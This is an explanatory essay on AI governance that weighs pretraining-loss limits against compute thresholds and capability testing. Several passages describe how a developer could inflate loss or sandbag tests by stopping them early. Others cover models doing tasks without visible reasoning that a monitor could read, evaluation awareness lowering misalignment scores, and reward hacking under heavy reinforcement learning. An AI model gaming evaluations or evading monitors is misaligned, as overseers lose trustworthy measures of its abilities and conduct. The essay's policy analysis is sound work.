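In his November article, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss to set "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The limits would be an industry standard based on loss "and other measurements". The proposal is therefore a voluntary way to slow the leading laboratories rather than a replacement for a clause in SB 53, though the limits could still serve as a legal trigger.

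Loss has some advantages over compute. It reflects better algorithms and data as well as larger runs, so a limit based on loss would still cover an efficient base model trained with few operations. It measures a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which some of the risks begin. According to 机器之心, Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and considers it a much better guide to ability than total compute.

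Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The company's unreleased November model was already at 0.732. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate METR found for 2026, the next models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. Laboratories would have to agree on a limit within that time, sooner than most governments could act.

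Differences between tokenizers are probably the easiest problem to fix. An auditor can measure every model on the same text and divide the loss by the number of characters rather than tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that comparisons among one company's own models matter most at first. A simple rule based on such comparisons would bar each developer from going below its current loss for a few months.

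Kaplan raised three objections to using loss as a limit that are harder to answer. The most obvious is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A cap set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap would leave. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted

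index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

where the loss doesn't depend on the tokenizer and c is the yearly gain among models with equally good bases. It came to 6.9 points, compared with 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole, or 52%. At that rate, two years under a cap would still add about 14 points, slightly less than the step from GPT-4o to o1. The range of uncertainty is wide, at 35% to 75%. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result holds for closed models. Developers under a cap would put more effort into post-training than these developers did, so a cap might slow progress by less than half. The gains from that extra effort might also run out sooner.

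Kaplan also objects that a developer can easily make its model's loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable.

A subtler version is easy to construct. Suppose a developer trains its model to give 5% of its probability, at every step, to a meaningless token that its software then removes. Each correct token now gets only 95% of its former probability, so the loss rises by

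−log(0.95) ≈ 0.05

The users would notice nothing, but 0.05 is about four months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, enough to move a model from the bottom of Pachocki's danger window to well above it.

An auditor who read the training code would find this trick. Other changes are harder to judge because a developer could have honest reasons for them. 机器之心 lists several from Kaplan's article, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or replacing ordinary next-token prediction with another objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer loses little by raising it, but to lower its score on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Davidmanheim disagrees and thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage. Kaplan is right about general ability, which customers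 pay for, but it is less clear that hiding one dangerous skill would lose a developer any sales.

Kaplan's last objection concerns safety. If laboratories can't improve their base models, they will probably apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller ones. A mistake in one of thousands of training environments can teach a model to pursue rewards in ways its developer never intended, and more intense training makes the effect worse.

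As evidence, Kaplan published misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that had gone through the same post-training process. Lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The pattern fits the claim that stronger base models learn good behaviour more readily. The evidence is thin, as Kaplan acknowledges, because Fable's awareness of evaluation may have improved its score. The comparison also doesn't test the main worry directly, which would require comparing small and large amounts of reinforcement learning on the same base model.

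Better base models are harder to monitor in one respect. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models improve too. There are safety arguments on both sides, but a separate limit on post-training, like MIRI's, would at least close off the route that worries Kaplan most.

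None of the test cases would cross a loss limit set for the frontier. The small student's base model is ordinary, and neither further training of GLM-5 nor new tools for R1 changes the original base model's loss. A loss limit is better suited to catching an efficient new base model that a leading laboratory trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think companies would notice crude cheating and could amend the standard. They worry more about algorithms that laboratories discover but can't yet use, because progress could catch up very quickly if the limit lapsed or someone stole the methods. They also point out that Pachocki didn't say who would decide whether a company had complied.

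Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. According to 机器之心, these include

- a broad capability index, measured after post-training
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it.

Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to allow. The company would also wait some days before using a new model for capability research, so that the evaluators could examine it first.

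### Compute decides who tests

The measures can be combined, with each serving a different purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats compute as a filter that triggers further scrutiny and recommends a way to update the threshold. In a combined system, developers would have to test any model that crossed a fairly low compute threshold, and any further requirements would depend on the results. A company whose research spending exceeded a certain level would have to test all its leading models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

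This greatly reduces the burden of covering too many models. A licence requirement at 10^24 operations would be absurd, but a testing requirement might not be. Training the 10-billion-parameter student model costs about $840,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so $3,600 of hacking tests would add less than half a percent. If the model scored poorly, its developer would file the result and carry on, but if it scored well, the developer would have to protect the weights and talk to the regulator before releasing them.

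The modified GLM-5 needs a separate rule. The simplest would require a new test whenever a company adds more than a set amount of training to a model already above the threshold. That amount could be far below Europe's one third, because exceeding it would trigger only a test, not the full duties of a provider. Testers could also have fine-tuned a copy of the original model for hacking before Z.ai released the weights, to see how capable it became. They couldn't have tried everything a later developer might, but they would have had a better idea of what a modest budget could add.

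Developers would still have no duties for R1 with new tools or for a small fine-tuning job like the one for s1. The combined design depends on the government's own repeat tests to cover these cases. The European Commission can designate models, so such tests could lead to legal duties in Europe, though not in California.

Each approach requires something different from a regulator:

| Approach | Staff | Access | Speed |
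|---|---|---|---|
| Moving compute line | A few analysts | Developers' compute totals, including unreleased models | A review at least every year |
| Ban above a compute limit | Inspectors and intelligence officers | Data centres, chip factories and training records | Days, for a large hidden cluster |
| Duties for large companies | Financial and technical auditors | Accounts, compute records and internal models | Yearly, with faster incident reports |
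| Capability tests | Skilled testers in each dangerous field | Models before release, with safeguards off | Before internal use, and again as tools improve |
| Loss limit | Auditors who can read training code | Base models, training data and code | Before reinforcement learning starts |
| Compute filter with tests | A small office for the filter, and skilled testers | Compute totals for everyone, full access for the models that do well | Days or weeks after a warning |

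Specialists who can bring out a model's full ability are the regulator's scarcest resource, and the combined approach saves their time. Developers could run a standard set of tests themselves, and the regulator's specialists would examine only the models that did well and a random sample of the others. The sample matters because a developer that wants to avoid duties can easily make its model do badly by stopping the test early.

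Access to information about models is mostly a legal question. California learns a model's compute total only if the developer chooses to disclose it. Embedded evaluators would see far more, but OpenAI and Anthropic have only promised to admit them, and those promises don't bind other developers.

Speed may be the hardest to provide. A wait of several days before internal use is long enough to run existing tests, but designing a test for an ability nobody anticipated takes longer. Pachocki expects the next models to have such abilities.
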